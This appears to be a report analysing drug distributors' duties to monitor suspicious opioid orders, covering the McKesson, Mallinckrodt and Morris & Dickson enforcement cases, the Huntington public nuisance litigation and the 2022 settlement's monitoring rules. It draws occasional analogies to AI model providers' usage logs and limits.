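Pay can make matters worse, because the person who decides may not bear the company's losses. Suppose a salesperson earns $3,000 a year in commission on the pharmacy, and the chance of a penalty is 10 percent, so the company would do better to drop the account. The salesperson would then be certain to lose the commission, whereas if the account stayed open, the company would bear any penalty, perhaps after the salesperson had left. McKesson told Fry that only its regulatory staff could raise thresholds and that their pay had never depended on sales targets for controlled drugs. It also said it left commonly diverted drugs out of its pay formulas. These are sensible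 safeguards, but even with those drugs excluded, a salesperson who earns commission on the pharmacy's other medicines still has a reason to keep the account.

A much larger F can make up for a small p. A distributor that loses its DEA registration can no longer sell controlled drugs, and its pharmacies may take the rest of their business elsewhere. If that would cost it $400 million, even a 0.1 percent chance of revocation ($400,000 in expected losses) would outweigh the profit from any ordinary pharmacy. But the threat has to be believable, and McKesson delivers about a third of all medicines in North America. A regulator would hesitate to revoke all its registrations when hospitals and honest pharmacies depend on the company.

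### Mallinckrodt and the customer's customer

Mallinckrodt was one of the largest makers of generic oxycodone. It sold mainly to distributors, so it could learn little about individual pharmacies from its own orders. It could learn more from a second set of records, called chargebacks.

A chargeback is a rebate that a manufacturer pays to a distributor. The manufacturer may agree on a price with certain pharmacies that is lower than what the distributor paid for the drug. If the distributor bought a bottle for $100 and must sell it to one of these pharmacies for $80, it claims the $20 difference from the manufacturer and, to support the claim, reports what the pharmacy bought. The manufacturer collects this information to work out discounts, but also learns from it where its tablets are going.

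The government alleged that Mallinckrodt knew its oxycodone was being diverted, largely out of Florida, between 2008 and 2011. The company allegedly kept encouraging the sales and failed to use chargebacks to judge whether orders were suspicious. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mallinckrodt settles with DOJ for $35M in opioid probe* cites a Washington Post estimate that about 500 million of its oxycodone pills reached Florida between 2008 and 2012, or 66 percent of all the oxycodone sold there. Mallinckrodt paid $35 million in July 2017, about 7 cents for each of those pills. It denied breaking the law but agreed that parts of its monitoring before 2012 did not meet the standards in the DEA's letters.

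The payment mattered less than Mallinckrodt's promise to use its records to identify risky buyers. The Department of Justice's *Mallinckrodt agrees to pay record $35 million settlement* described the aim as getting manufacturers to "know your customer's customer". The DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement* with Mallinckrodt required the company to tell the DEA whenever it concluded from chargebacks or other information that a pharmacy or other downstream buyer posed a risk of diversion. Each report had to identify the buyer and the distributor, give the dates and quantities if known, and explain the concern.

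A manufacturer can also use chargebacks to spot a pharmacy that splits its purchases among several wholesalers, because all of them may send it claims. The government's allegations included orders from pharmacies that Mallinckrodt knew were buying from several distributors. But chargeback records cover only the manufacturer's own products, and they arrive after the distributor has shipped the drugs. That is too late to stop that sale, though the manufacturer can use the records to prevent later ones.

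The law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) saw the case as an attempt to extend a manufacturer's monitoring duty from its customers to its customers' customers. No court ruled on whether the law already required this. The agreement bound only Mallinckrodt and lasted three years, but the company has since gone beyond reporting. *Cut Off Without Warning*, a guide by the law firm Frier Levitt, advises pharmacies that buy Mallinckrodt's drugs through wholesalers on what to do when the company restricts their purchases.

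The case for this duty is strongest when the supplier already holds the information and using it takes little effort. An AI developer that sells through a cloud reseller might receive usage records to calculate its share of the revenue, and it could also search them for signs of misuse. But a duty that depends on what a supplier knows gives it a reason to collect less information. Mallinckrodt could hardly stop collecting chargeback data, because it needed the data to pay the right discounts, but a model provider can more easily keep fewer logs or leave all the records with the reseller.

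### Morris & Dickson: 12,000 large orders and three reports

Morris & Dickson, of Shreveport, Louisiana, was the country's fourth-largest drug distributor, with revenue of about $4 billion a year. Between January 2014 and April 2018, it sent the DEA three suspicious order reports. The DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) compares these with an estimate that the company had shipped 7,252 unusually large orders of oxycodone and 4,948 of hydrocodone.

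A DEA statistician produced the estimate by comparing each order with the same pharmacy's other orders. He found the range covered by the middle half of the orders and flagged any order that exceeded the top of that range by more than three times the range's width. For example, if the middle half ran from 200 to 400 tablets, he would flag an order above 1,000.

The company's expert, Kenneth Weinstein, had several good objections. The statistician had compared orders with later ones, which the distributor could not have seen at the time, and had ignored differences in package size. He had also looked at single orders, when a pharmacy could spread a large purchase over several. When the statistician recalculated using only earlier orders, the total barely changed, at 12,038, but the company pointed out that the second list contained substantially different orders from the first. The figure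 is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem and does not show that any particular order was diverted. The DEA replied that it did not need an exact count, because the company had admitted that its system was inadequate.

That system flagged an order only if it was more than ten times the customer's average over the previous 90 days. It then emailed or texted a compliance officer, and the order shipped unless the officer stepped in, even if the officer was busy or away. A provider runs the same risk if its classifier only sends an alert and lets the request through in the meantime.

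Morris & Dickson also paid an outside firm for reports on what its pharmacies dispensed, and the reports showed many red flags. At Wellness Pharmacy, controlled drugs made up between 64 and 69 percent of prescriptions. Another customer, Wilkinson Family Pharmacy, bought more than 4.5 million oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from the company between 2014 and 2017, according to Goodman and Mustian (2024), in *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis*. The pharmacy's owner was later sentenced to six years in prison. Morris & Dickson dropped 42 pharmacies between 2014 and 2016 but sent the DEA only one report in that time. Dropping them may have protected the company, but a pharmacy that loses one wholesaler can look for another, and the company had given the DEA almost no warning.

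In May 2018 the DEA charged the company and tried to suspend its registrations immediately. The company hired consultants and built a system that held orders for review. It reported about 3,915 suspicious orders in the 11 weeks or so after mid-May. The reports came once a penalty was likely, as they had at McKesson's Aurora center.

The DEA's administrative law judge recommended revoking Morris & Dickson's registrations in August 2019, after the company had paid a separate civil penalty of $22 million. The DEA's administrator, Anne Milgram, did not revoke them until May 2023, and the company kept shipping in the meantime. The DEA attributed part of the delay to the company's requests for more time, first because of the pandemic and later to negotiate. Louis Milione, a former head of the DEA's diversion control division, had consulted for Morris & Dickson and testified as its expert witness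 before returning to the agency as Milgram's deputy. The DEA said he had had no contact with the people deciding the case.

Milgram concluded that the DEA could not trust the company with a registration because it had not shown that it understood the extent of its wrongdoing. She added that other distributors would learn from a lesser sanction that they could neglect their duties for years if they invested in compliance once caught. The DEA gave the company 90 days before the order took effect, and the two sides settled. Morris & Dickson admitted wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of stricter reporting (DEA, 2024). Together with the earlier penalty, it paid $41 million, or about 1 percent of one year's revenue.

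The DEA did not explain why it had changed its mind. The settlement secured an admission and spared the company's roughly 600 employees and its honest customers a shutdown. But by the agency's own reasoning, it set the wrong example for other distributors.

### The regulator's own failures

The government is partly to blame for a low p. In 2016, Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which narrowed the DEA's power to suspend a registration before a hearing, its fastest remedy. The DEA can use this power only if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, which the act defined as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse unless the DEA suspends the registration. That is hard to show for a distributor, because a pharmacist and usually a doctor stand between its warehouse and the patient. A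 distributor can also stop supplying the worst pharmacies just before the DEA acts and argue that the danger has passed.

Supporters of the 2016 law wanted a clearer standard and fewer interruptions to patients' supplies. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a 2017 law review article that the law had made it almost impossible to suspend a distributor immediately. The law's effect is hard to isolate because the DEA was already issuing far fewer immediate suspensions before 2016. The DEA issued one against Morris & Dickson in May 2018, but withdrew it 16 days later, after the company obtained a temporary court order against the suspension.

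The DEA also made poor use of the reports it demanded. In September 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general criticized the agency for responding slowly to the rise in opioid abuse. He found that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders was badly incomplete because most companies sent their reports to field offices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2020 that the DEA did not analyze the industry's data enough to spot problems early.

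Morris & Dickson cited the 2019 review in its defense, arguing that the DEA would have ignored its reports anyway. The DEA called this a distraction. The company had a point about the value of reporting, but, like Southwood, it had no excuse for shipping the drugs.

The Justice Department brought another case in December 2022, against AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), one of the three largest distributors. It alleged that the company had failed to report at least hundreds of thousands of suspicious orders since 2014 and had changed its monitoring system so that it flagged fewer. At $10,000 an order, the maximum penalty when McKesson settled, 200,000 unreported orders could bring $2 billion in penalties. AmerisourceBergen denied the claims and accused the government of picking out a handful of unrepresentative pharmacies. In November 2023 a federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed part of the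 case and let the rest proceed. It is unclear whether the two sides have settled since.

Recent cases against pharmacy chains have taken years to resolve. In 2026 Walmart agreed to pay $50 million to end a nearly six-year-old federal suit, according to Law360's *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million over claims that it had filled unlawful prescriptions beginning in October 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *CVS Agrees to Pay $315M for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

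## Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen: liability for shipping too much

McKesson, Mallinckrodt and Morris & Dickson paid the federal government over failures to monitor orders, and the government did not have to prove that any particular shipment had hurt anyone. The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and Cabell County brought a harder case in 2017, when they sued the three largest drug distributors to make them pay for repairing the damage that opioids had done to the whole community. The distributors won in the trial court in 2022, lost on appeal in October 2025, and won again before the same judge in November 2026. The city and county plan to appeal again.

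### The claim

The defendants were AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, which together hold about 90 percent of the American market for distributing opioids. A panel of federal judges chose the suit as a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties to thousands of similar suits judge what theirs are worth. The panel also told both sides to simplify the case. The plaintiffs, who were local governments, dropped every claim except public nuisance, which alleges that a defendant has unreasonably interfered with a right held by the whole community. Public nuisance cases traditionally concern matters such as highways, harbors and clean water. The plaintiffs did not have to show that a distributor had knowingly helped anyone break the law, which is a separate ground of liability.

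Judge Barbara Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. She lists what a plaintiff has to show under West Virginia law:

1. The defendant unreasonably interfered with a public right, such as the right to public health.
2. The defendant's conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
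3. A remedy exists that would abate the nuisance, that is, end or repair it.

Nobody disputed that the harm was severe. Between 2001 and 2018, 1,151 people died of drug overdoses in Cabell County, 1,002 of them from opioids. By 2017, more than one in ten of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted.

The number of tablets shipped is less certain than news reports suggest. ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial* gives 81 million over eight years, but the trial judge, David Faber (2022), found in *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al* that this figure combines shipments from different periods, starting in 1996 for Cardinal and ending in 2018 for all three companies. Between 2006 and 2014, the three companies shipped about 51.3 million tablets of oxycodone and hydrocodone to the area's retail pharmacies, or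 roughly 38 a year for every resident.

The plaintiffs took a financial risk by going to trial. According to Carrier Management (2025), West Virginia's communities had stayed out of a national settlement worth up to $21 billion because they hoped to recover more. Anthony Majestro, a lawyer for the county, told the reporter Eric Douglas that the same distributors settled with the rest of the state's cities and counties for $400 million the day after Faber's first judgment. Huntington and Cabell County received no money from that settlement.

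### Limits that rise with the orders

Each distributor gave every pharmacy a monthly limit, or threshold, for opioids and flagged orders that reached it. According to Keenan, AmerisourceBergen averaged a pharmacy's monthly orders over the previous four months and multiplied the result by three. Cardinal sorted pharmacies into small, medium and large, and multiplied the average monthly order for each size by four. McKesson applied a multiplier to the pharmacy's own past purchases.

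A limit calculated from a customer's own orders rises whenever the customer orders more. Suppose a pharmacy normally buys 10,000 tablets a month, the distributor recalculates its limit every month with AmerisourceBergen's formula, and the pharmacy starts ordering just under the limit:

| Month | Average of the previous four months | Limit, and approximate order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
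| 2 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 23,750 | 71,250 |
| 4 | about 39,000 | about 117,000 |

In four months the pharmacy buys about 263,000 tablets instead of 40,000, and the system flags none of its orders. Its orders can keep growing by about 65 percent a month indefinitely. Lowering the multiplier from three to two would only slow this to about 35 percent. A pharmacy that increased its orders by 20 percent a month would be even harder to notice. After a year it would be buying almost nine times as much, yet no order would exceed 1.6 times its recent average. The filter at Masters avoided this problem by using the highest recent month itself as the limit.

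One pharmacy can barely raise a limit like Cardinal's. In a group of 100 pharmacies that average 10,000 tablets, one that jumps to 40,000 raises the average to 10,300 and the limit from 40,000 to 41,200. But the formula gives smaller customers a lot of room. A pharmacy that normally buys 5,000 tablets can increase its orders eightfold before reaching the limit. The formula also doesn't detect an increase that all the pharmacies share, because the average rises with them. A distributor could apply both tests and hold any order that fails either. A model provider that automatically raised a deployer's usage limit in line with its past traffic would have the same problem as AmerisourceBergen.

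Faber traces the three-times formula to a program that AmerisourceBergen's predecessor started in 1998 with the DEA's written approval. Some of the agency's field offices asked for a higher multiplier. In those years the company reported orders above the limit and shipped them anyway. In April 2007 the DEA suspended the company's Orlando warehouse over sales to internet pharmacies. By June the company had a new program that grouped pharmacies by type and size, kept the multiplier of three, and held orders above the limit for review. The DEA and the company presented the program to the industry together that September.

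In 2012, Cardinal switched to estimating how busy a pharmacy was from the number of prescriptions it filled for all drugs, and used national data to work out how much of each drug a pharmacy that busy would normally need. This is a better basis for a limit because a pharmacy can hardly raise the limit by ordering more opioids alone.

Employees could also change a limit by hand, and the appeals court paid more attention to this than to the formulas. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them to the DEA as suspicious, or about 2 percent. Keenan gives other examples:

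- AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its "primary business". Less than a year later, the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying opioids.
- An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that were close to their limits and invited them to request an increase, so that "a bunch of orders" would not go to the DEA.
- McKesson appears to have raised one pharmacy's limit by roughly 30 percent because it was aggressively marketing its opioid business to doctors and to the owner of a pain clinic.

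The companies had an innocent explanation for some of this. A pharmacy that reaches its limit in the last week of the month may have to turn away patients with genuine prescriptions. McKesson's 2008 program made that more likely, because staff could not release a blocked order and could only raise the limit for later ones. This may help explain why some McKesson employees described the increases as "almost automatic". Cardinal's employees testified that they investigated requests thoroughly.

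If the standard from the Masters case applies, each of the 759 orders needed a proper inquiry. AmerisourceBergen's staff may have cleared many of them after such an inquiry, so the 775 orders do not prove that the company broke the rule 759 times.

### Counting the orders the companies should have stopped

Faber heard the case without a jury between May and July 2021, with testimony from 70 witnesses. The plaintiffs needed an estimate of how many orders the distributors should have stopped. James Rafalski, a former DEA investigator, applied six tests to the companies' shipments, and Faber's judgment gives the share of each company's oxycodone tablets that each test flagged:

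| Test | AmerisourceBergen | Cardinal | McKesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: above the pharmacy's six-month high, plus every later order | 91% | 93% | 88% |
| B: above a six-month high, without the later orders | 29% | 66% | 20% |
| C: above twice the state or national average | 82% | 82% | 60% |
| D: above three times that average | 65% | 56% | 25% |
| E: above 8,000 tablets a month | 82% | 77% | 53% |
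| F: above a fixed daily maximum | 97% | 96% | 93% |

The results range from 20 to 97 percent, depending almost entirely on the choice of test. Rafalski preferred test A, which assumes that the distributor never cleared the first flagged order and therefore flags everything the pharmacy ordered afterward. A defense expert said that 96 percent of the orders it flagged were flagged only because of that assumption. Test B avoids the assumption but, as Rafalski applied it, fixed each pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total in the first six months of data and never raised it, even when doctors began to prescribe more. He said he would not use the other four tests.

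Faber also objected that Rafalski had not examined any of the flagged orders before writing his report and could not say how many met a genuine medical need. Many of the companies' old investigation files were missing, and Rafalski had taken this to mean that no investigation could have cleared the orders. Faber answered that federal law does not require distributors to keep such files for any minimum period, and that he had heard credible testimony about the companies' inquiries.

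Most of these criticisms are fair. In the Masters case, the DEA judged the company by the company's own program, and Rafalski did not do this for any of the three defendants. The 775 orders are better evidence than his percentages because AmerisourceBergen's own system had flagged them. But the missing files are more troubling than Faber allowed. If a supplier is allowed to discard the record of an inquiry, it can later say that it made one, and the plaintiff has little evidence to rebut the claim. A lawsuit against a model provider could face the same problem if the provider had deleted its logs after 30 days.

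The plaintiffs also failed to identify a local pharmacy that bought from one of the three companies and was diverting drugs. The only pharmacy proven to have diverted drugs, A-Plus Care Pharmacy, bought its opioids from another wholesaler. The plaintiffs concentrated on Safescript, which AmerisourceBergen supplied from 2004 until the DEA raided it and shut it down in 2012. Faber found no evidence that anyone had diverted a single pill from Safescript. He noted that AmerisourceBergen had investigated the pharmacy in 2007 and found nothing wrong, and had reported some of the pharmacy's orders every year from 2007 to 2011.

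Much of that investigation relied on a form, photographs and a description from Michael Perry, the local sales executive. He visited Safescript about every other week for several years and testified that he never saw a red flag. Only two witnesses knew much about Cardinal's most disputed customer, and one of them was also a salesman. Sales staff are useful witnesses because they see a pharmacy more often than anyone else in the company, but their interest in keeping the account makes them a poor choice to judge the pharmacy.

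### The 2022 judgment

On July 4, 2022, Faber ruled for the distributors on several grounds, each sufficient on its own. He predicted that West Virginia's highest court would not extend public nuisance to the sale of products, because doing so would invite lawsuits over any product with a known risk, however useful. He also found that the companies had acted reasonably. As he read the Controlled Substances Act, they only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illicit market, and he had seen no proof that they supplied any.

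Faber attributed the volume of opioids to doctors. From the 1990s, medical opinion moved toward treating long-term pain with opioids. In 1997 the West Virginia Board of Medicine told doctors that they need not fear discipline for prescribing even large doses if they documented them properly. Faber did not consider it unreasonable for distributors to supply pharmacies with the drugs they needed to fill lawful prescriptions.

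He added that the choices of doctors, pharmacists and the people who diverted the drugs broke the chain of causation between the shipments and the harm. He also rejected the remedy, reasoning that a court could order a distributor to stop causing a nuisance but could not make it pay to treat the consequences.

### What the appeals court decided

Because the claim depended on state law, the Fourth Circuit first asked West Virginia's highest court whether conditions caused by distributing a controlled drug can be a public nuisance. The Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024) explained that an answer of no would decide the appeal. In May 2025 the state court declined to answer, saying it could not do so while the parties still disputed the facts, as Legal Newsline reports. Two of the five participating judges would have answered yes.

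The Fourth Circuit therefore made its own prediction and set aside Faber's judgment on October 28, 2025. Keenan reasoned that West Virginia's highest court had always defined public nuisance broadly and had never excluded harm from products. The distributors argued that product liability law was the proper route, but she answered that product liability compensates individuals for their own injuries, while a nuisance claim lets a government address harm to the whole community, including people who never used the product.

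Courts in other states disagree about this. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court held that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. It said Oklahoma courts had for a century confined such claims to crimes and to physical damage or offensive activities affecting property. In December 2024 Ohio's supreme court also rejected such claims, but because a state statute had abolished them for the sale of products. Keenan declined to follow Oklahoma and pointed out that West Virginia has no statute like Ohio's. Federal courts in Alaska, California and Washington State have allowed nuisance claims over opioids. A company that sells an AI model nationwide could likewise face a nuisance claim in one state that courts in another would dismiss.

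The Fourth Circuit also corrected Faber's account of the duty. Distributors must check each order against the 1971 rule, even one from a pharmacy with a good reputation. Keenan wrote that much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy is plainly serving the illicit market. The ruling is consistent with the Masters decision but goes further by letting local governments use the duty in a claim for the cost of the harm.

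The correction matters because West Virginia law lets a plaintiff show that conduct was unreasonable by proving it was unlawful. If the conduct was lawful, the judge weighs its usefulness against the gravity of the harm and how easily the defendant could have avoided it. Faber had read the statute too narrowly and gone straight to the weighing test, so the Fourth Circuit told him to reconsider. It did not decide that any of the three companies had broken the law. A model provider with no comparable statutory duty would face only the weighing test, where the usefulness of its product counts in its favor.

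The Fourth Circuit ruled that abatement can include money to repair the harm. The plaintiffs wanted about $2.5 billion over 15 years for prevention, treatment, recovery and help for vulnerable groups. Keenan did not approve this plan and left Faber free to reduce it. In *MCC Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P. Memo Opinion Abatement* (2025), a Baltimore City Circuit Court judge took a similar view of money as abatement in the city's nuisance suit against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen.

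### What stayed open about cause

The Fourth Circuit did not find that the distributors had caused the epidemic, but Keenan explained how Faber should approach the question. Someone else's later decision does not release a careless company from liability if the company could reasonably have foreseen that decision. A later act breaks the chain of causation only if it operates independently and is the sole proximate cause, and the defendant has to prove this. David Frederick, who argued the plaintiffs' appeal, said the distributors should have foreseen the epidemic because pharmacies kept ordering more, according to My Buckhannon's *A West Virginia community continues to fight against opioid distributors*.

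Keenan told Faber to consider both the raised limits and the few doctors who wrote a large share of the prescriptions. In a given year, the top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40 percent of the opioid tablets. One of them, Deleno Webb, prescribed over 14 million tablets between 1997 and 2017, more than 2,500 per working day. Another, Philip Fisher, prescribed more than 10 million between 1997 and 2012. Both eventually lost their medical licenses.

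The distributors did not receive the prescriptions, but a data analyst testified that they had access to dispensing data that would have revealed such doctors, and the distributors did not dispute this. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers that included both men.

These figures weaken the argument that doctors acted in good faith. Most of the county's doctors could have prescribed honestly while a handful of others wrote prescriptions for a large share of the tablets. A high volume does not prove that a doctor is dishonest, since a pain specialist will prescribe more opioids than a pediatrician, but it was a good reason to ask the pharmacies questions.

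Even if the harm was foreseeable, the plaintiffs had to show that obeying the law would have reduced it. Suppose a distributor ships a million tablets to a town, including 300,000 in orders it should have held and investigated. If proper inquiries would have cleared 200,000 of these, it should have refused to ship the other 100,000. If the pharmacies could have bought half of those from another wholesaler, the refusals would have kept 50,000 tablets, or 5 percent of the total, out of the town. A plaintiff needs evidence for each step and must then connect the 50,000 tablets to addiction and deaths.

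A court should give less weight to the possibility that a buyer could have ordered elsewhere when the defendants are the three companies that control 90 percent of the market. Each had the same duty to refuse a suspicious order. If each could escape liability because one of the others would have filled the order, none would ever be liable.

It is harder to prove that a failure to report caused harm. In 2022 Faber found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the DEA would have closed any of the pharmacies if the companies had reported more orders. That finding is hard to fault, given how little the DEA did with the reports it already had.

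### The second judgment

When the case returned to Faber, the distributors argued that the appeals court had left his findings of fact intact, according to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026). Paul Farrell, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Faber at a hearing in May 2026 that the judge had made those findings under the wrong standard. Both arguments had some merit, because the Fourth Circuit had set aside Faber's conclusions on unreasonable conduct and on the break in the chain of causation but had not revived Rafalski's estimates or identified a pharmacy that was diverting drugs.

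Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) dates the 243-page ruling to Wednesday the 18th, while *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules* (Beck, 2026) dates it to Thursday the 19th.

The reasoning resembles that of the 2022 decision. Faber wrote that the volume of opioids came overwhelmingly from the change in medical practice, and that most doctors had prescribed in good faith. Distributors received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions. He found no competent evidence that illegal prescribing had brought the drugs into the area. He took the plaintiffs to be arguing that the volume was unreasonable in itself, and asked how filling bulk orders for drugs prescribed in good faith could be unreasonable.

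The plaintiffs answer that the law required the distributors to block suspicious orders, whoever wrote the prescriptions. They have the better argument about the duty. A distributor can judge the size, frequency and pattern of an order without seeing a prescription. It has to investigate a suspicious order even though it may find that honest doctors are behind the increase.

Faber's reasoning is stronger on causation. If genuine prescriptions account for most of the increase, proper inquiries would have cleared most of the orders, and the tablets would have arrived anyway. The plaintiffs needed to show which orders would have failed a proper inquiry, and Rafalski's tests could not do this. In Washington State's 2026 trial of Albertsons, a supermarket chain with its own pharmacies, the judge also treated poor monitoring and proof of harm as separate questions.

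A model provider would find it harder to argue that it saw only bulk orders, since reading logged prompts and replies is more like reading prescriptions than counting tablets. The logs make misuse easier to foresee, and they may also make causation easier to prove by connecting a particular reply to a particular injury.

Farrell told Jenkins that the plaintiffs will appeal. The Fourth Circuit decides questions of law afresh, but it normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact if they are plausible on the evidence. In 2025 the plaintiffs avoided this deference by showing that Faber had misread the statute. If he has now applied the correct standard, they will have to show that his findings about the doctors, the pharmacies and the raised limits were clearly wrong.

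## The 2022 opioid settlement: a monitoring system written out in detail

While Huntington and Cabell County pursued their lawsuit, most other state and local governments settled with the same three distributors. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and to monitor pharmacies under a common set of rules. These rules fill 54 pages, compared with one paragraph for the 1971 regulation on suspicious orders, and are probably the fullest written account of how a supplier should watch its customers.

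Payments began in May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). In return, the governments gave up their claims over the companies' opioids. AmerisourceBergen's *Distributors Approve Opioid Settlement Agreement* puts McKesson's share at up to $7.4 billion, almost 50 times the record penalty it paid in 2017. The companies still dispute the allegations.

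The rules are in an exhibit to the agreement, *Injunctive Relief* (2022). They took effect in July 2022 and run until about April 2032. They apply to independent and chain retail pharmacies, but not to hospital pharmacies. They cover nearly all controlled drugs with a medical use, including opioids, the stimulant Adderall and the sedative Xanax. Some of the checks apply only to ten "highly diverted" drugs, such as oxycodone, hydrocodone, fentanyl and alprazolam (the drug in Xanax).

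### Separating compliance from sales

Each distributor must have a chief diversion control officer, who reports either to the executive in charge of American drug distribution or to the company's top lawyer. Only the compliance department or qualified outside consultants may approve new pharmacies, set their limits, drop them or report suspicious orders. Sales staff may not take part in these decisions or influence the pay, promotion or dismissal of compliance staff, but they must pass on what they learn about a pharmacy. Under these rules, AmerisourceBergen could ask a salesman like Michael Perry what he had seen at Safescript, but could not leave the investigation to him.

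The separation from sales is incomplete. The executive in charge of distribution presumably also cares about the division's revenue, and the committee that oversees the monitoring program may include senior executives whose duties include managing sales. The committee must report to the chief executive and the board every quarter, which at least makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

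The agreement bars distributors from tying salespeople's commission to targets for controlled drugs, though commission may depend on total sales, including controlled drugs. Distributors also cannot cut an employee's pay because the compliance department suspended or dropped a pharmacy. Salespeople therefore have less reason to defend an account that compliance staff want to close.

The rule is less clear about a pharmacy that chooses to leave because the distributor questioned its orders, as Hephzibah threatened to leave Morris & Dickson. The salesperson might then lose the commission on all the pharmacy's other medicines. Commission on total sales still rewards salespeople for bringing in new pharmacies, whatever those pharmacies order.

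### Questionnaires, visits and red flags

Before a distributor sells controlled drugs to a new pharmacy, its compliance staff must interview the pharmacist in charge and obtain a completed questionnaire. The pharmacy must list its other distributors and disclose whether any of them has stopped supplying it. If the pharmacy is already in business, it must also name the top ten prescribers of highly diverted drugs to its customers, and staff must review 90 days of its sales data. Staff check the answers against outside sources where feasible and look up any disciplinary record.

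If a red flag remains after further inquiry, the distributor may not begin selling controlled drugs to the pharmacy and must report the refusal to the state. If it accepts the pharmacy, it must write down why. A documented decision made in good faith cannot by itself count as a breach. This protection gives staff a reason to keep the kind of records that were missing in the Huntington trial.

Distributors must keep checking pharmacies after taking them on as customers. Each year, every distributor must collect new questionnaires from 500 pharmacies, made up of the 250 largest buyers of highly diverted drugs and a sample of others. Compliance staff or consultants must also visit pharmacies "as necessary", sometimes without notice, but the agreement sets no minimum number of visits.

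The agreement lists nine red flags but gives figures for only a few of them:

| What the distributor examines | Figure in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Orders of all highly diverted drugs compared with uncontrolled medicines | None |
| Orders of each highly diverted drug compared with uncontrolled medicines | None |
| Growth in controlled drugs well above growth in other medicines | None |
| Orders of high-risk forms of a drug | Names certain strengths, such as 2 mg alprazolam, but no quantities |
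| Patients who live far from the pharmacy | None |
| Cash payments for controlled drugs | None |
| The pharmacy's leading prescribers | Office more than 50 miles away, or five or fewer prescribers behind more than 50% of prescriptions for highly diverted drugs |
| Discipline or police action over controlled drugs | Within the past five years |
| Another distributor has cut the pharmacy off | One such cut-off |

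Each distributor chooses the figures the settlement leaves out, and an outside monitor judges whether they are reasonable. One distributor could flag a pharmacy when highly diverted drugs reach 15 percent of the pharmacy's orders, while another could wait until 30 percent. This leaves much of the judgment with the distributors, as the DEA has long preferred.

The test for prescribers addresses a pattern like the one in Cabell County. If a pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions for highly diverted drugs and five doctors wrote 510 of them, the distributor must investigate. A pharmacy in a small town with four doctors will always fail this test, and the distributor then has to find out whether those doctors are the only ones nearby.

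### Limits and blocked orders

At Masters, an order above the limit was supposed to prompt a telephone call. *Injunctive Relief* instead defines a threshold as the total amount of a drug that a distributor will let a pharmacy buy in a given period. The distributor must set a threshold before its first shipment of controlled drugs and review it at least once a year.

A statistical model normally produces the limit. It has to take account of:

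- the pharmacy's size, judged by how many uncontrolled medicines it buys or dispenses or how many prescriptions it fills
- the pharmacy's own past orders or sales
- the orders of pharmacies in similar areas
- the risk that people will divert the particular drug

The measure of size resembles the one Cardinal adopted in 2012. But the agreement does not specify how much weight the model should give to past orders. If past orders count most, limits could still rise with orders, as they did at AmerisourceBergen.

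A pharmacy that wants a higher limit must give a reason. Compliance staff then review three months of its sales, visit the pharmacy if necessary and record their decision. The distributor may not suggest an increase or warn a pharmacy that it is close to its limit, as an AmerisourceBergen employee had done. It also may not tell a pharmacy its specific limits or explain how it calculates them.

When a distributor blocks an order that exceeds the limit, it must report the order to every participating state that wants such reports. It may not ship any order it reports. The report must explain in up to 250 characters why the order is suspicious, and saying only that the order is of unusual size is not enough.

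AmerisourceBergen told pharmacies to expect more flagged items. It would automatically cancel and report each one, and ship the rest of the order. The DEA's 2020 proposal gave distributors two options, refusing a suspicious order or investigating it, and automatic cancellation means always refusing. This prevents employees from shipping suspicious orders "with reservation", as they did at Masters, but it also skips the investigation that could have cleared an honest pharmacy's order.

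The agreement does not quite require this. The outside monitor must examine a sample of the orders shipped above the limit, which implies that distributors will ship some. But cancelling an order is cheaper than investigating it and carries less legal risk.

Grounds for cutting off a pharmacy's controlled drugs include repeated red flags that it cannot explain, refusal to supply data, false answers on the questionnaire, and an excessive number of suspicious orders with no other explanation. The distributor must then tell the state within five business days. Morris & Dickson had no such duty when it dropped pharmacies with almost no notice to the DEA.

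### The outside monitor

The three companies pay for an independent monitor, whom they choose jointly with a committee of six states. The monitor's normal budget is $3 million a year for all three companies combined. Every year the monitor examines a sample of each company's files on new pharmacies, raised limits, continuing checks, dropped pharmacies and orders shipped above the limit. It also reviews each company's pay rules, its figures for red flags and its method of setting limits.

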